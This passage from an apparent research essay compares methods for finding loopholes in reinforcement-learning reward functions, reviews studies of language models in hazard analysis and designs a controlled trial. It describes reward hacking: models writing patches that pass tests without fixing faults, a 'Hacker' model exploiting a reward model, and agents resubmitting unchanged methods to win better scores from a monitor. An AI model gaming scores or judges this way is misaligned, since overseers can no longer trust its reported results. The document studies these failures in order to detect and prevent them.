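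A coding agent could also do some of the checking by programming the suspected exploits in a simulator. If a program can check most findings, a designer can accept a long list with low precision, and how the model produced the list matters less. The choice of method still matters if checking needs a person, or if the model keeps missing the same loopholes.

### Six arms

People can write the list alone, a model can write it alone, or they can work together. Each arrangement can use an open prompt or a structured one:

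| Who writes the list | Open prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | Free brainstorming | Guide words, STPA or a checklist |
| A model alone | "List the loopholes in this reward function" | A separate request for each guide word and element |
| People with a model | They exchange ideas in any order | They work through the same table |

An experiment needs the first four cells to show whether structure helps a model more than a person, and all six to show what happens when the two work together. None of the studies below covers all six.

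### ChatGPT and STPA in 2023

In an early experiment, *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) asked ChatGPT 78 questions about three versions of a water heater. Each question combined an STPA guide phrase, such as "too early", with a control action and a dangerous event. One was whether opening the inflow valve too early could overheat the water.

The two researchers then classified every word in the answers. They found something correct and useful in 64 per cent of them and an error in 59 per cent. The share of incorrect words rose from 11 per cent for the simplest heater to 36 per cent for the most complicated.

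No one answered the same questions without a model, so the experiment can't show whether ChatGPT did better or worse than a person would. The questions also named hazards that had already been enumerated using the guide phrases, so ChatGPT only judged each suggestion.

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, came closer to comparing a model with people. They used ChatGPT to list unsafe control actions for an automatic emergency brake and a system that manages electricity demand, then compared the results with published STPA analyses by human experts. After a single request, ChatGPT listed some actions the experts had missed but missed some of theirs. When the researchers took it through STPA step by step, it listed everything in the published analyses and more. It did best when experts reviewed each answer before asking the next question.

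Those experts contributed their own knowledge and extra time, while the published analysts had no second attempt. The result is therefore at least as much evidence for taking a second look as for using a model.

Qi and colleagues also tested three ways of wording the request on 38 control actions in the electricity system. The first was a plain question. The second added general instructions for ChatGPT, such as to act as a safety expert and avoid repetition. The third spelled out the parts of an unsafe control action, including STPA's four types.

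| Comparison | Difference in correct actions per request | Difference in the share that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| General advice against plain question | +1.3 (not significant) | +3 points (not significant) |
| STPA wording against plain question | −0.2 (not significant) | +9 points |
| STPA wording against general advice | −1.5 | +6 points |

The STPA wording gave a shorter but more precise list than general advice did. Qi and colleagues suggest it made ChatGPT more conservative. The difference of 1.5 was only just significant (p = 0.04), and they tried only one STPA wording. All three prompts also asked about one control action at a time, so even the plain question had some structure, and the experiment compares levels of detail within STPA rather than STPA with free brainstorming.

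ChatGPT also had trouble following the method's definitions. *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), a set of slides, reports that when ChatGPT was asked for hazards of a satellite, none of its answers met the definition in the *STPA Handbook*. After a correction, it offered the failure of an onboard processing unit, although Leveson and Thomas tell teams not to name components in hazards.

### HAZOP and FMEA with later models

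Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same prompt and the same diagram of pipes and instruments. All four produced worksheets that closely resembled one prepared by experts, with similarity scores (F1) above 86 per cent, but only 19 to 37 per cent of the scenarios were valid.

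These results are compatible because a false entry can use nearly the same words as a true one. For example, "The robot earns 10 points for a read without a delivery" describes a real loophole in the parcel robot's reward function, but "The robot earns 10 points for a delivery without a read" is wrong. Scoring a model's findings by textual similarity to a reference list could easily give credit for both.

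Gemini produced the most scenarios, averaging 34.3 per worksheet. If its share of valid scenarios fell within the reported range, about 7 to 13 of these were valid. Llama's worksheets cost about one cent each, so the time needed to remove invalid scenarios matters far more than the price of generating them.

In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) looked for failures that people had missed in the Radiation Planning Assistant, software that plans radiotherapy. Physicists, engineers and software developers who knew the system each used one of four language models and chose their own prompts. Some gave the model the user manual, and others asked about particular risks.

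The models produced 190 possible failures. The team rejected 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and removed 67 duplicates, which left 79 that were absent from earlier FMEAs by human experts. Those earlier analyses had listed 68 failures for one type of treatment and 290 for a wider set of tasks.

Most of the 79 failures seemed minor. Their average risk priority number was 36, and only three exceeded 125, the threshold for high risk. The highest-scoring failure was that staff might skip a manual check because they assume the software or a colleague has done it. One of the earlier FMEAs had already listed "necessary physics QA not performed". Nair and colleagues count the skipped check as new because it has a different cause, but a stricter rule for merging findings might have removed it.

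This is reasonable evidence that a model can add to an existing list. It doesn't show that the model was necessary, because no second group searched without one. A second group might also have found new failures. When two human teams applied FMEA to the same antibiotics, each listed 33 failures that the other missed. The radiotherapy team also set aside failures that were already known, so we can't tell how many of the original 290 the models would have found on their own.

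Other studies leave similar gaps. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) reports a study in which ChatGPT and Gemini applied STPA and another systems-based method on their own, and it found weaknesses in both models' analyses. *Beyond Words* (2024) cites an experiment in which a model trained for security risk analysis outperformed six human experts in less time. *Bringing Order Amidst Chaos* (2025) describes a similar test in which the model and seven experts assessed 40 prepared samples, an easier task than thinking of a risk that nobody has mentioned. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), a review of work up to May 2026, concludes that researchers have tested many of these systems on only a few examples, and that there is too little evidence that the results are repeatable or useful to experts.

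### Automated researchers against 28 people

The largest recent comparison of people and models is about fixing bad behaviour rather than listing hazards. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study from August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built agents with Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller models, including deception and reward hacking. The agents proposed training methods, tried them and received a score on public benchmarks. For seven of the ten behaviours, the researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with AI safety experience.

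The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the two sides worked under very different conditions:

| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | About one idea each | About 150 scored methods for each behaviour |
| Feedback | None | A score after each attempt |
| Time | Up to 8 hours each | Up to 48 hours, with five agents in parallel |
| Cost per hour | $150 per person | About $4 per agent, excluding the training hardware |

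Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas. They also warn that picking the best of about 150 noisy scores makes the agents look better than they are. If 150 methods were equally good and random noise had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average.

The people had the larger budget in dollars. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $128 in model use, while one person's full eight hours cost $1,200. Which side had the advantage therefore depends on whether the budget is measured in attempts, hours or money.

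Even a fair version of this contest would provide little evidence about listing loopholes, because an agent looking for a repair needs only one good method and can measure its progress on the benchmarks. Listing loopholes requires finding many different ones, with no score to show how many are still missing.

### How many findings are different?

Models tend to repeat themselves. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had a model write 4,000 short research ideas per topic and found that only about 200 were distinct. Counting findings without removing duplicates would therefore overstate a model's results even more than a team's.

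Newer work gives little reason to think the problem has gone away. Nair and colleagues used four models and varied prompts, but 46 per cent of the radiotherapy failures they considered relevant were duplicates. In the Anthropic study, 98 per cent of the methods for reducing sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) used the same basic approach, as did 95 per cent of those for power-seeking. The agents shared a literature survey and could read one another's results, so some of this similarity was imitation. Neither study repeats the 2024 count, so we can't say whether newer models produce a larger share of distinct ideas.

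Using models from different companies may not help much. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) ran the same STPA procedure with models from four companies and found that the models differed in how much they listed but agreed on the substance. The lists it compared were of losses, such as injury or property damage, which are the easiest part of STPA to agree on, so the models might differ more on exploits.

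Chen and colleagues pushed a model towards less obvious ideas by running two more searches in which a second model rejected any proposal that wasn't novel enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power-seeking, while the human ideas scored 36 and 41. A language model gave these scores, and the novel methods had mixed results in a further test of behaviour. A designer looking for loopholes could similarly give the model its earlier findings and ask for exploits that need a different repair.

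Running the model many times also helps, but only if each run has a realistic chance of finding the loopholes that earlier runs missed. Suppose the parcel robot has 20 loopholes, and the model lists each of the 12 obvious ones in 80 per cent of its runs. Ten runs will almost certainly find all 12. If the model lists each of the other eight in 2 per cent of runs, 100 runs will find about seven of them. If it lists each in only 0.1 per cent of runs, 100 runs will probably find none or one. A designer who sees the same 12 loopholes run after run can't tell which case applies without a very large number of runs.

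### Models that audit rewards

A few projects use models to attack rewards directly. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), one language model, the Hacker, learns to write answers that a reward model overrates. A second, the Auditor, learns to detect those answers from the reward model's internal representations. Exploits learned in one domain can cause failures in another, which supports the idea that old exploits help predict new ones.

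However, the Hacker finds exploits by training against the reward, so it is closer to the agents that build a reference list than to a reviewer who writes a list beforehand. Rajan's audit of coding tasks, in which models wrote patches that passed the tests without fixing the fault, is closer to such a reviewer. It can happen before any training, and each loophole it finds comes with a working example. Repeated runs of the same model added only a few new findings.

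No people attempted the tasks in Rajan's audit. There seems to be no published trial in which people and models list the loopholes in a reward function before training and researchers then score both lists.

### Who writes first?

When people and a model work together, the order in which they work may matter. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues that engineers who start from a model's list do worse for four reasons. They look mainly for the kinds of hazard already on the list, put most of their effort into checking its entries, and drop ideas of their own that the model didn't mention. Managers who see how quickly the model works may also give them less time.

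Siddique turns this into a mathematical model and gives an example in which a person alone finds 85 per cent of hazards and a language model alone finds 65 per cent:

| Arrangement | Share of hazards found |
|---|---|
| Model writes first, one person reviews | 68% |
| Model does only the paperwork | 84% |
| Three people and the model work separately, then merge their lists | 88% |
| Person writes first, then the model looks for gaps | 90% |

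The first figure combines three guesses about attention and one about time. Siddique assumes that reviewers can think of only 80 per cent of the possible hazards, keep 30 per cent of their effort for searching, and retain 70 per cent of the findings that the model lacks. Multiplying these gives 0.168, so reviewers would keep about 17 per cent of their normal ability to find what the model missed. Assuming 40 per cent less time as well reduces this to about 10 per cent.

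Siddique calls the numbers illustrative, and the ranking depends heavily on one of them. The example cuts the time for the person who reviews the model's list but not for the person who writes first. If both have the full time, writing first still does better, by 90 per cent to 70. If both have their time cut equally, the person who writes first finds only 51 per cent before the model helps, and the final figures are 67 per cent for writing first and 68 per cent for reviewing. Starting with people may therefore bring no benefit if the deadline is too short for them to do the job properly.

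Diemert and Weber found that reading ChatGPT's explanations made them think critically and often led to further insights, even when an explanation was wrong. But they were specialists evaluating a new tool, so they probably read more carefully than a busy designer would.

Still, the risk is plausible, because Luo and Toubia found that examples lowered knowledgeable people's scores, and a model's list is a long set of examples. Asking people to hand in their own findings before they see the model's list takes almost no effort. It also lets experimenters see what the people and the model each contributed, which is impossible if they keep only the combined list.

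### Remembered exploits and generous judges

A model that lists "the robot waves one parcel repeatedly" may be adapting the CoastRunners story from its training data instead of analysing the reward function. The designer learns about the loophole either way, but a trial on familiar exploits is a poor guide to how well the model would find unfamiliar ones.

Remembered cases also blur the comparison between prompts. A model that answers an open prompt from memory is in effect using a checklist. If open and structured prompts do equally well, it could be because the model draws on the same remembered cases for both.

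This problem could affect some results more than others. The expert analyses that Qi and colleagues used were already public, so ChatGPT might have seen them, which would make it less impressive that it listed everything in them. Nair and colleagues removed every failure that the earlier FMEAs had listed, so remembering those FMEAs couldn't have increased their count of 79.

Experimenters could test whether a model is recalling known loopholes by changing the reward function slightly. If they reward only the first read of each barcode, scanning one parcel repeatedly no longer earns anything extra. A model that still lists this loophole is probably repeating an example from its training data.

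Models' risk scores for the failures they find may also be unreliable. In the radiotherapy study, the models gave the 79 new failures an average risk priority number of 110, three times the experts' 36. Part of the gap exists because the team kept the higher of the models' scores for duplicate failures. The experts' scores may be wrong too, since the antibiotic teams' scores didn't match reported incidents. But a designer who used the models' scores to decide what to check first would have seen much higher risks than one who used the experts' scores.

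A second model can act as judge, but it may miss the same errors as the first. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving everyone wrongly confident in the result. An agent may also learn to produce what the judge approves. Chen and colleagues' monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance. A model that generates findings could similarly reword a rejected finding until the judge accepts it. For reward loopholes, the safest judge is usually a calculation or a simulator run, because its result doesn't depend on how convincing the finding sounds.

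### Does structure help a model more than a person?

The best argument that a structured method helps a model more than it helps people is that a model can follow a tedious procedure without tiring, giving the last combination as much attention as the first. HAZOP teams skip steps and lose concentration, so they often get less from guide words than they should. Separate questions also make the model consider parts of the reward function that an open prompt might almost never reach. If the model mentions the end of the episode in one run out of a thousand, asking about it directly should help far more than another hundred open requests. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* argues that structure also helps the people who review the results, since simple requests to list hazards often produce inconsistently structured output that is hard to trace.

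The opposing argument is that structured methods help a model less than they help a designer. The model's training data probably covered guide words, STPA and dozens of old exploits, so a structured prompt may add little, whereas a designer may never have heard of any of them. A detailed procedure can also make a model's answers too cautious, as the STPA wording seems to have done with ChatGPT, or lead it to fill a worksheet with invalid scenarios. And no arrangement of prompts will reveal that this particular warehouse reuses boxes with old labels on them.

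The evidence slightly favours dividing the reward function into parts for a model, but it doesn't favour prescribing the form of the model's answers in detail. ChatGPT covered the experts' unsafe control actions when Qi and colleagues took it through STPA step by step, but not when they made a single request. Their most detailed wording produced fewer correct actions than general advice did. These results come from one old model and two systems. The models in the HAZOP and FMEA studies are also older than the Claude Opus 4.8 agents in the Anthropic study, and a newer model might divide up the problem without being told to.

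A designer using a language model doesn't have to choose between guide words and brainstorming, because the model can do both for a few cents and the designer can merge the lists. The choice still matters for people, who can't spend the same day on both methods, and for deciding which of the model's findings they should check.

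## How to run a fair trial on a reward function

A search of preprints and the web using a few queries found no published trial in which people used different methods to list a reward function's loopholes before training, but one may exist.

Some studies come close to a fair trial. *RL-STPA* adapts control-loop analysis to reinforcement learning and demonstrates it on a simulated drone that delivers parcels in a forest. Analysts split the mission into phases, such as avoiding obstacles and landing, and test the trained drone against disturbances such as wind and sensor noise. They look for hazards by experiment after training, but a designer should have a list of loopholes before then. The study also covers only one drone and does not compare methods.

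Other researchers have run experiments on reward design. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), people designed a reward function for moving around a grid, working on either one environment at a time or all of them at once. The researchers measured how long people took and how well the resulting rewards performed. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) tested a metric for how well a reward function matches a person's preferences, and had 11 practitioners each work under three conditions. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) used separate groups for a similar purpose. These studies show that controlled experiments on reward design are feasible, but their participants were trying to produce a good reward function, not to list the ways one could go wrong.

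### Which earlier results carry over

Results about how people work are the most likely to carry over from other fields. Students in Diehl and Stroebe's experiments produced fewer ideas when they had to wait for a turn, and there is no obvious reason reward designers would be different. Reviewers disagreed about antibiotics, collision warnings and desktop calendars, so they will probably disagree about reward functions too.

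The ranking of the methods is less likely to carry over, because an unlikely event in a chemical plant stays unlikely, while an agent that earns reward from one will repeat it. A few rewards may not be enough, though. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, every pattern that took hold had first earned between 234 and 804 rewards. Their original model produced the 14 patterns so rarely that a judge that accepted every one would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 answers per training step, or fewer than nine in a run of 300 steps. Runs without planted examples showed no exploitation. Guide words produce many odd possibilities, so they could be more useful on a reward function than on a plant, but only if the agent can come across some of those possibilities during training.

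Cheap testing could also change the ranking. A HAZOP team usually has to discuss a doubtful hazard, whereas a reward designer can often program the suspected exploit and calculate its return. The execution checks in Rajan's audit of 49 coding tasks cost $14.36 in model use. If false alarms are this cheap to dismiss, the long lists from HAZOP and STPA are less of a disadvantage. But the test has to distinguish exploits from correct fixes. When Rajan didn't show the attacking model the correct fix, 28 of the 91 patches that passed the tests turned out to be that fix. The saving also disappears when a finding depends on something the simulator lacks, such as old labels on reused boxes.

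### What reward designers overlook

The study by Booth and colleagues is the best evidence about who would take part in such a trial. Its 30 participants had studied or used reinforcement learning at four American research universities. All but one were students, 17 of them doctoral students. Each had an hour to train an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal was to avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Participants wrote a reward function by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

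Even in this simple world, 53 per cent submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task. Booth and colleagues found this by calculating the best policy under each reward function, without relying on a training run. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of the reward functions were valid, compared with only 47 per cent when they were in opposite corners.

One participant gave the agent 0.3 points per step for being hungry but not thirsty. An agent that stands at the water and drinks can earn up to 60 points in 200 steps, and the best policy was to drink for ever. The parcel robot's designer made the same mistake with barcode reads. Most participants (83 per cent) chose their numbers by ranking how good each state was, and only 30 per cent mentioned rewards adding up over time.

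People who brainstorm freely may miss small rewards that an agent can collect repeatedly. The guide word MORE prompts them to look for these, as does a checklist that includes the CoastRunners boat, but a one-line reminder might work just as well. In a fair trial, every participant should therefore read that training maximises the total reward over an episode, so that any lead a structured method has must come from something other than this reminder.

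This evidence is indirect, because the participants wrote their own reward functions under time pressure rather than criticising somebody else's. People may be better at spotting other people's mistakes. Professional designers may also do better than students, although in a separate survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92 per cent said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

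### The four arms

The trial needs four arms, each made up of people working alone. The number of independent units determines what a trial can detect, so using teams of four would require four times as many people. Advocates of HAZOP and STPA may object because these are normally team methods, but researchers can still pool several people's lists afterwards to see what a team without meetings would have found.

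- **Guide words:** Participants apply the 11 guide words to each reward term, each sensor and the rule for ending an episode, and then consider the elements in pairs.
- **STPA:** Participants define losses and hazards, draw the control structure, list unsafe control actions and look for their causes.
- **Checklist:** Participants answer questions based on known exploits, together with those sanity checks from Knox and colleagues that don't need a trained agent. Whoever writes the checklist must finish it without seeing the trial's reward functions.
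- **Free brainstorming:** Participants list whatever loopholes occur to them. They get no categories, unlike the "ad hoc" readers in the software inspection experiments, who had a list of eight kinds of fault.

Some people in the brainstorming arm will go through the reward function term by term without being asked. The researchers shouldn't forbid it, since a designer left alone might do the same, but they should record it.

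Participants should not use a language model, because anyone who asks one for ideas is no longer testing the assigned method. Researchers can test models separately with the same four sets of instructions.

The table lists the main design choices and the bias that each one removes.

| Choice | Bias it removes |
|---|---|
| Assign people to arms at random, within bands of experience | Able or keen people choose the same method |
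| Use several unpublished reward functions | People remember exploits, or one reward function happens to suit one method |
| Give everybody the same description and simulator | Some people know more about the system |
| Allow the same total time | A longer session looks like a better method |
| Use equally competent instructors | Good teaching looks like a good method |
| Hide the method from the scorers | Scorers favour the method they believe in |
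| Register the scoring plan in advance | Researchers choose the measure that suits their favourite |

The description used for both methods has to be complete. If it leaves out the rule for ending an episode, for example, nobody can find a loophole in that rule. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely, only one thoroughly described the reward function, the discount factor (how much less a later reward counts), the conditions for ending an episode and the length of a time step.

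Both hospital teams in the study by Potts and colleagues missed problems that lay outside their shared diagram. The trial should therefore provide the code and the simulator instead of a ready-made diagram, and let each method divide up the system in its own way. If participants ask questions, the researchers should send the answers to everyone working on that reward function.

### Time and instruction

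Potts and colleagues gave one team two hours and the other six, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the method. Equal time is harder to define than it looks, though, because STPA takes much longer to learn than brainstorming. One solution is to give everybody six hours in total and let training use up part of it:

| Arm | Training (hours) | Reviewing (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Free brainstorming | 0.5 | 5.5 |
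| Checklist | 1 | 5 |
| Guide words | 2 | 4 |
| STPA | 3 | 3 |

These figures are guesses that a pilot should test. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner lengthened their sessions after pilot participants asked for more time and a complete worked example. Nine of the ten participants in the hospital study thought the process needed more time, including all five who had the longer session.

If total time is equal, the trial measures what a newcomer achieves in one day. This puts STPA at a disadvantage, because a designer has to learn it only once, and three hours of training spread over 20 reward functions adds just nine minutes to each. The researchers should therefore report training time separately and have participants record the time of each finding. If participants split their review time equally between two reward functions, the STPA arm has 90 minutes for each, and the researchers can also compare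 what all four arms had found after 90 minutes on each function. This second comparison is imperfect, because people who know they have longer may start more slowly.

Mylius expects even specialists in system safety to spend a few weeks learning STPA, so three hours of training won't produce an expert. The trial would therefore compare beginners, which is a relevant comparison for most reward designers. To compare experts, researchers would have to recruit experienced users of every method.

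The instructors could also bias the result. The three people in Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's pilot all knew STPA well, and one was developing software for it. Their suggestions could easily have improved the STPA materials more than those for the other methods. In a new trial, advocates of each method should teach it or at least approve its materials, and all the instructors should have similar teaching experience. The brainstorming arm needs a committed instructor too, or its participants may feel they are only there for comparison.

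Participants in all four arms can practise on the same reward function, but its loopholes should differ from those in the trial. If everyone practises on the parcel robot and sees it wave a parcel, they will all start the trial with one exploit to check for.

### Planted defects and their repaired twins

Researchers should plant defects in some of the reward functions so that they know some of the loopholes in advance. The others should be ordinary reward functions whose loopholes become known only through training and directed tests. The people who plant the defects shouldn't know which methods the trial compares, or they may choose defects that suit one of them.

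Each planted defect should appear in one version of a reward function and not in another. One version of the parcel robot's reward function might reward every barcode read, and the other only the first read of each barcode. Suppose 70 per cent of the checklist arm list repeated scanning as a loophole for the first version, and 50 per cent list it for the second, where it earns nothing extra. Most of them are then reciting a familiar exploit, and only the difference of 20 percentage points is evidence that people read the rule. A trial without the second version would credit the checklist arm with the full 70 per cent.

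Lyu and colleagues used a similar rotation, splitting their 14 patterns into three groups and planting each group at a low, medium and high rate in turn, so that no pattern had a permanent advantage. In a trial of listing methods, each participant would see only one version of any reward function, and every version would appear equally often in each arm.

The researchers also need to train agents with several algorithms and settings when they build the reference list. Booth and colleagues found a reward function that averaged 232,055 well-fed steps over 5,000 training episodes with one algorithm and only 107 with another. Deng and colleagues found that the onset of hacking depends on several parts of the training recipe, not just on the starting model. If the list came from a single recipe, a team could score well by guessing the researchers' settings.

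### Scoring without knowing the method

A simulator can settle many findings, but not whether an unexpected behaviour counts as a defect. Rajan compared 873 software patches that had passed their tests with the correct fixes. Of these, 169 behaved differently from the correct fix on a case that the task described. A language model classified 60 of the 169 as wrong and most of the others as harmlessly different, for example in ordering or formatting. A second model, which wasn't given the first one's verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 but classified another 32 as wrong. The number of defects therefore ranged from 56 to 92, depending on how the two models' verdicts were combined.

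Scorers who know which method produced a finding could easily resolve such doubtful cases in that method's favour. They should see only reworded findings in random order, and the researchers should publish the results twice, once with the doubtful cases counted as real and once with them counted as false. If the methods rank differently in the two counts, the trial is inconclusive.

The registered plan should name one main result, such as recall on the full reference list with every loophole counting equally. It should also set the rules for merging findings, excluding participants and ending the trial. If researchers instead tested eight measures and reported whichever showed a significant difference, they would have a 34 per cent chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5 per cent threshold, assuming the methods were equally good and the measures were independent. The chance would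 be lower if the measures were related, but still above 5 per cent.

Lyu and colleagues show that committing to predictions in advance is practical in this field. For ten runs, they recorded which pattern should take hold first and the range of training steps in which it should happen. They were right about the pattern in nine runs, and in all nine it took hold within the predicted range. Because they had recorded every prediction, they couldn't quietly omit the wrong one.

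### How many people it takes

The number of people depends on how much recall varies between participants who use the same method. No published figure exists for reward loopholes, so the calculation below rests on assumptions:

- The standard deviation of participants' recall is 0.12.
- The smallest difference worth detecting is 0.10, or two loopholes out of 20.
- The trial should have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size, which statisticians call its power.
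- The chance of a false positive should be 5 per cent.

The usual approximation for the number of people in each arm is:

n = 2σ²(a + b)² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation, δ is the difference, a is 1.96 for a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, and b is 0.84 for 80 per cent power. This gives 2 × 0.0144 × 7.85 / 0.01, or about 23 people per arm.

That is enough to compare one structured method with brainstorming. Comparing three methods with brainstorming raises the probability that at least one will appear better by chance. A simple correction is to divide the 5 per cent by three, which raises a to 2.39 and the requirement to about 31 people per arm, or 124 in total.

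The standard deviation makes a large difference:

| Standard deviation of recall | People per arm, one comparison | People per arm, three comparisons | Total for four arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 11 | 14 | 56 |
| 0.12 | 23 | 31 | 124 |
| 0.16 | 41 | 54 | 216 |
| 0.20 | 63 | 84 | 336 |

The assumed standard deviation of 0.12 may be optimistic if each person reviews only one reward function. Suppose everybody has the same ability and an independent 40 per cent chance of finding each of 20 loopholes. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.11 in the share found, so a total of 0.12 allows for very little real difference between people. With two reward functions and 40 loopholes, luck contributes about 0.08, so each participant should review at least two.

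Three units per arm would be far too few. By the same formula, a trial that small could detect only differences of about 0.27 or more, or about 0.37 after a correction for tiny groups. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had three group reports per method and still found significant differences, because their standard deviations were only 0.03 to 0.06. But each report combined the work of seven people, and the figures were shares of everything the groups had listed, so those standard deviations are a poor guide to how much individual recall would vary. A pilot with about ten people per arm would give a better estimate.

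A trial with 124 people would be expensive, but not unreasonably so. At six hours each, participants would work 744 hours, which comes to about $30,000 at the $40 an hour that Booth and colleagues paid. Instructors, scorers and training runs would add to that. Recruitment may be harder, since the trial needs about four times as many people as Booth and colleagues found at four universities.

If only 46 people are available, it is better to split them between guide words and brainstorming than to spread them over four arms. With 11 people per arm and three comparisons, the trial could detect only differences of about 0.17 or more.

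### Should each person use more than one method?

In a crossover design, each participant uses two methods on different reward functions, and half of the participants start with each method. Researchers compare each person's two scores, so differences in ability between people matter less. If the correlation between the two scores is 0.5, about 12 people could be enough to detect a difference of 0.10, while a design with separate arms would need 46.

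If the same people try both methods, they may carry over what they learned from the first. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* could use the same 11 people in all three conditions because researchers can take a metric away again, but they can't make people forget guide words. Suppose guide words really raise recall by 0.10, and people who brainstorm afterwards keep 0.06 of that gain. Those people would show a gap of only 0.04 between the methods, while people who brainstorm first would show the full 0.10. The average would be 0.07, understating the benefit of guide words.

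A crossover is worth this risk when very few participants are available and the first method has little effect on how they use the second, for example when researchers compare two checklists. It is a poor way to compare any structured method with free brainstorming.

A compromise that keeps much of the benefit is to have everybody brainstorm on one reward function first, then assign them at random to the four arms for the rest of the trial. The researchers can use the first session's results to adjust for each person's ability. With the same correlation of 0.5, the trial would need about 23 people per arm instead of 31. Practice from the first session helps all four arms, and nobody brainstorms after learning a structured method. The drawback is that each participant must attend an extra session.

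### Results that would decide the argument

Before the trial, advocates of each method should agree on what the possible results would mean.

| Result | Position it would favour |
|---|---|
| Guide words or STPA beat brainstorming by 0.10 or more in equal total time | That method is worth using even once |
| STPA leads after 90 minutes on each reward function, but not in equal total time | STPA is worth learning for people who review many reward functions |
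| The checklist leads on familiar kinds of loophole and trails on unfamiliar ones | Checklists help, but only as a supplement |
| Brainstorming matches the structured methods, and all four arms find much the same loopholes | Designers should brainstorm and save the training time |
| Recall is equal, but different methods find different loopholes | Designers should combine methods |
| The winner changes from one reward function to another | No method is best in general |

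To call the methods equal, the researchers need to show that any difference is small, not just that it isn't statistically significant. With 31 people per arm and a standard deviation of 0.12, a measured difference of zero would have a margin of error of about 0.06 either way, so the researchers could fairly say that the methods differ by less than 0.10. With three people per arm, the margin would be about 0.27, and the trial could miss even a large advantage.

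If two methods have equal recall but low overlap, the designer should also measure the overlap between people who use the same method, because they may find different loopholes too. Suppose everybody finds 8 of 20 loopholes. If two people who both use guide words typically share 5 findings, they find 11 different loopholes between them. If a guide-word user and a brainstormer typically share only 2, they find 14, which is three more than a second guide-word user would have brought the total to. If both kinds of pair share 5, the designer should ask another person to use whichever method takes less effort.

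The trial can measure this well, because an arm of 31 people contains 465 pairs who used the same method, and two such arms give 961 pairs who used different methods. The pairs aren't independent, because each person appears in many of them, so the researchers should calculate the uncertainty by resampling people, not pairs.
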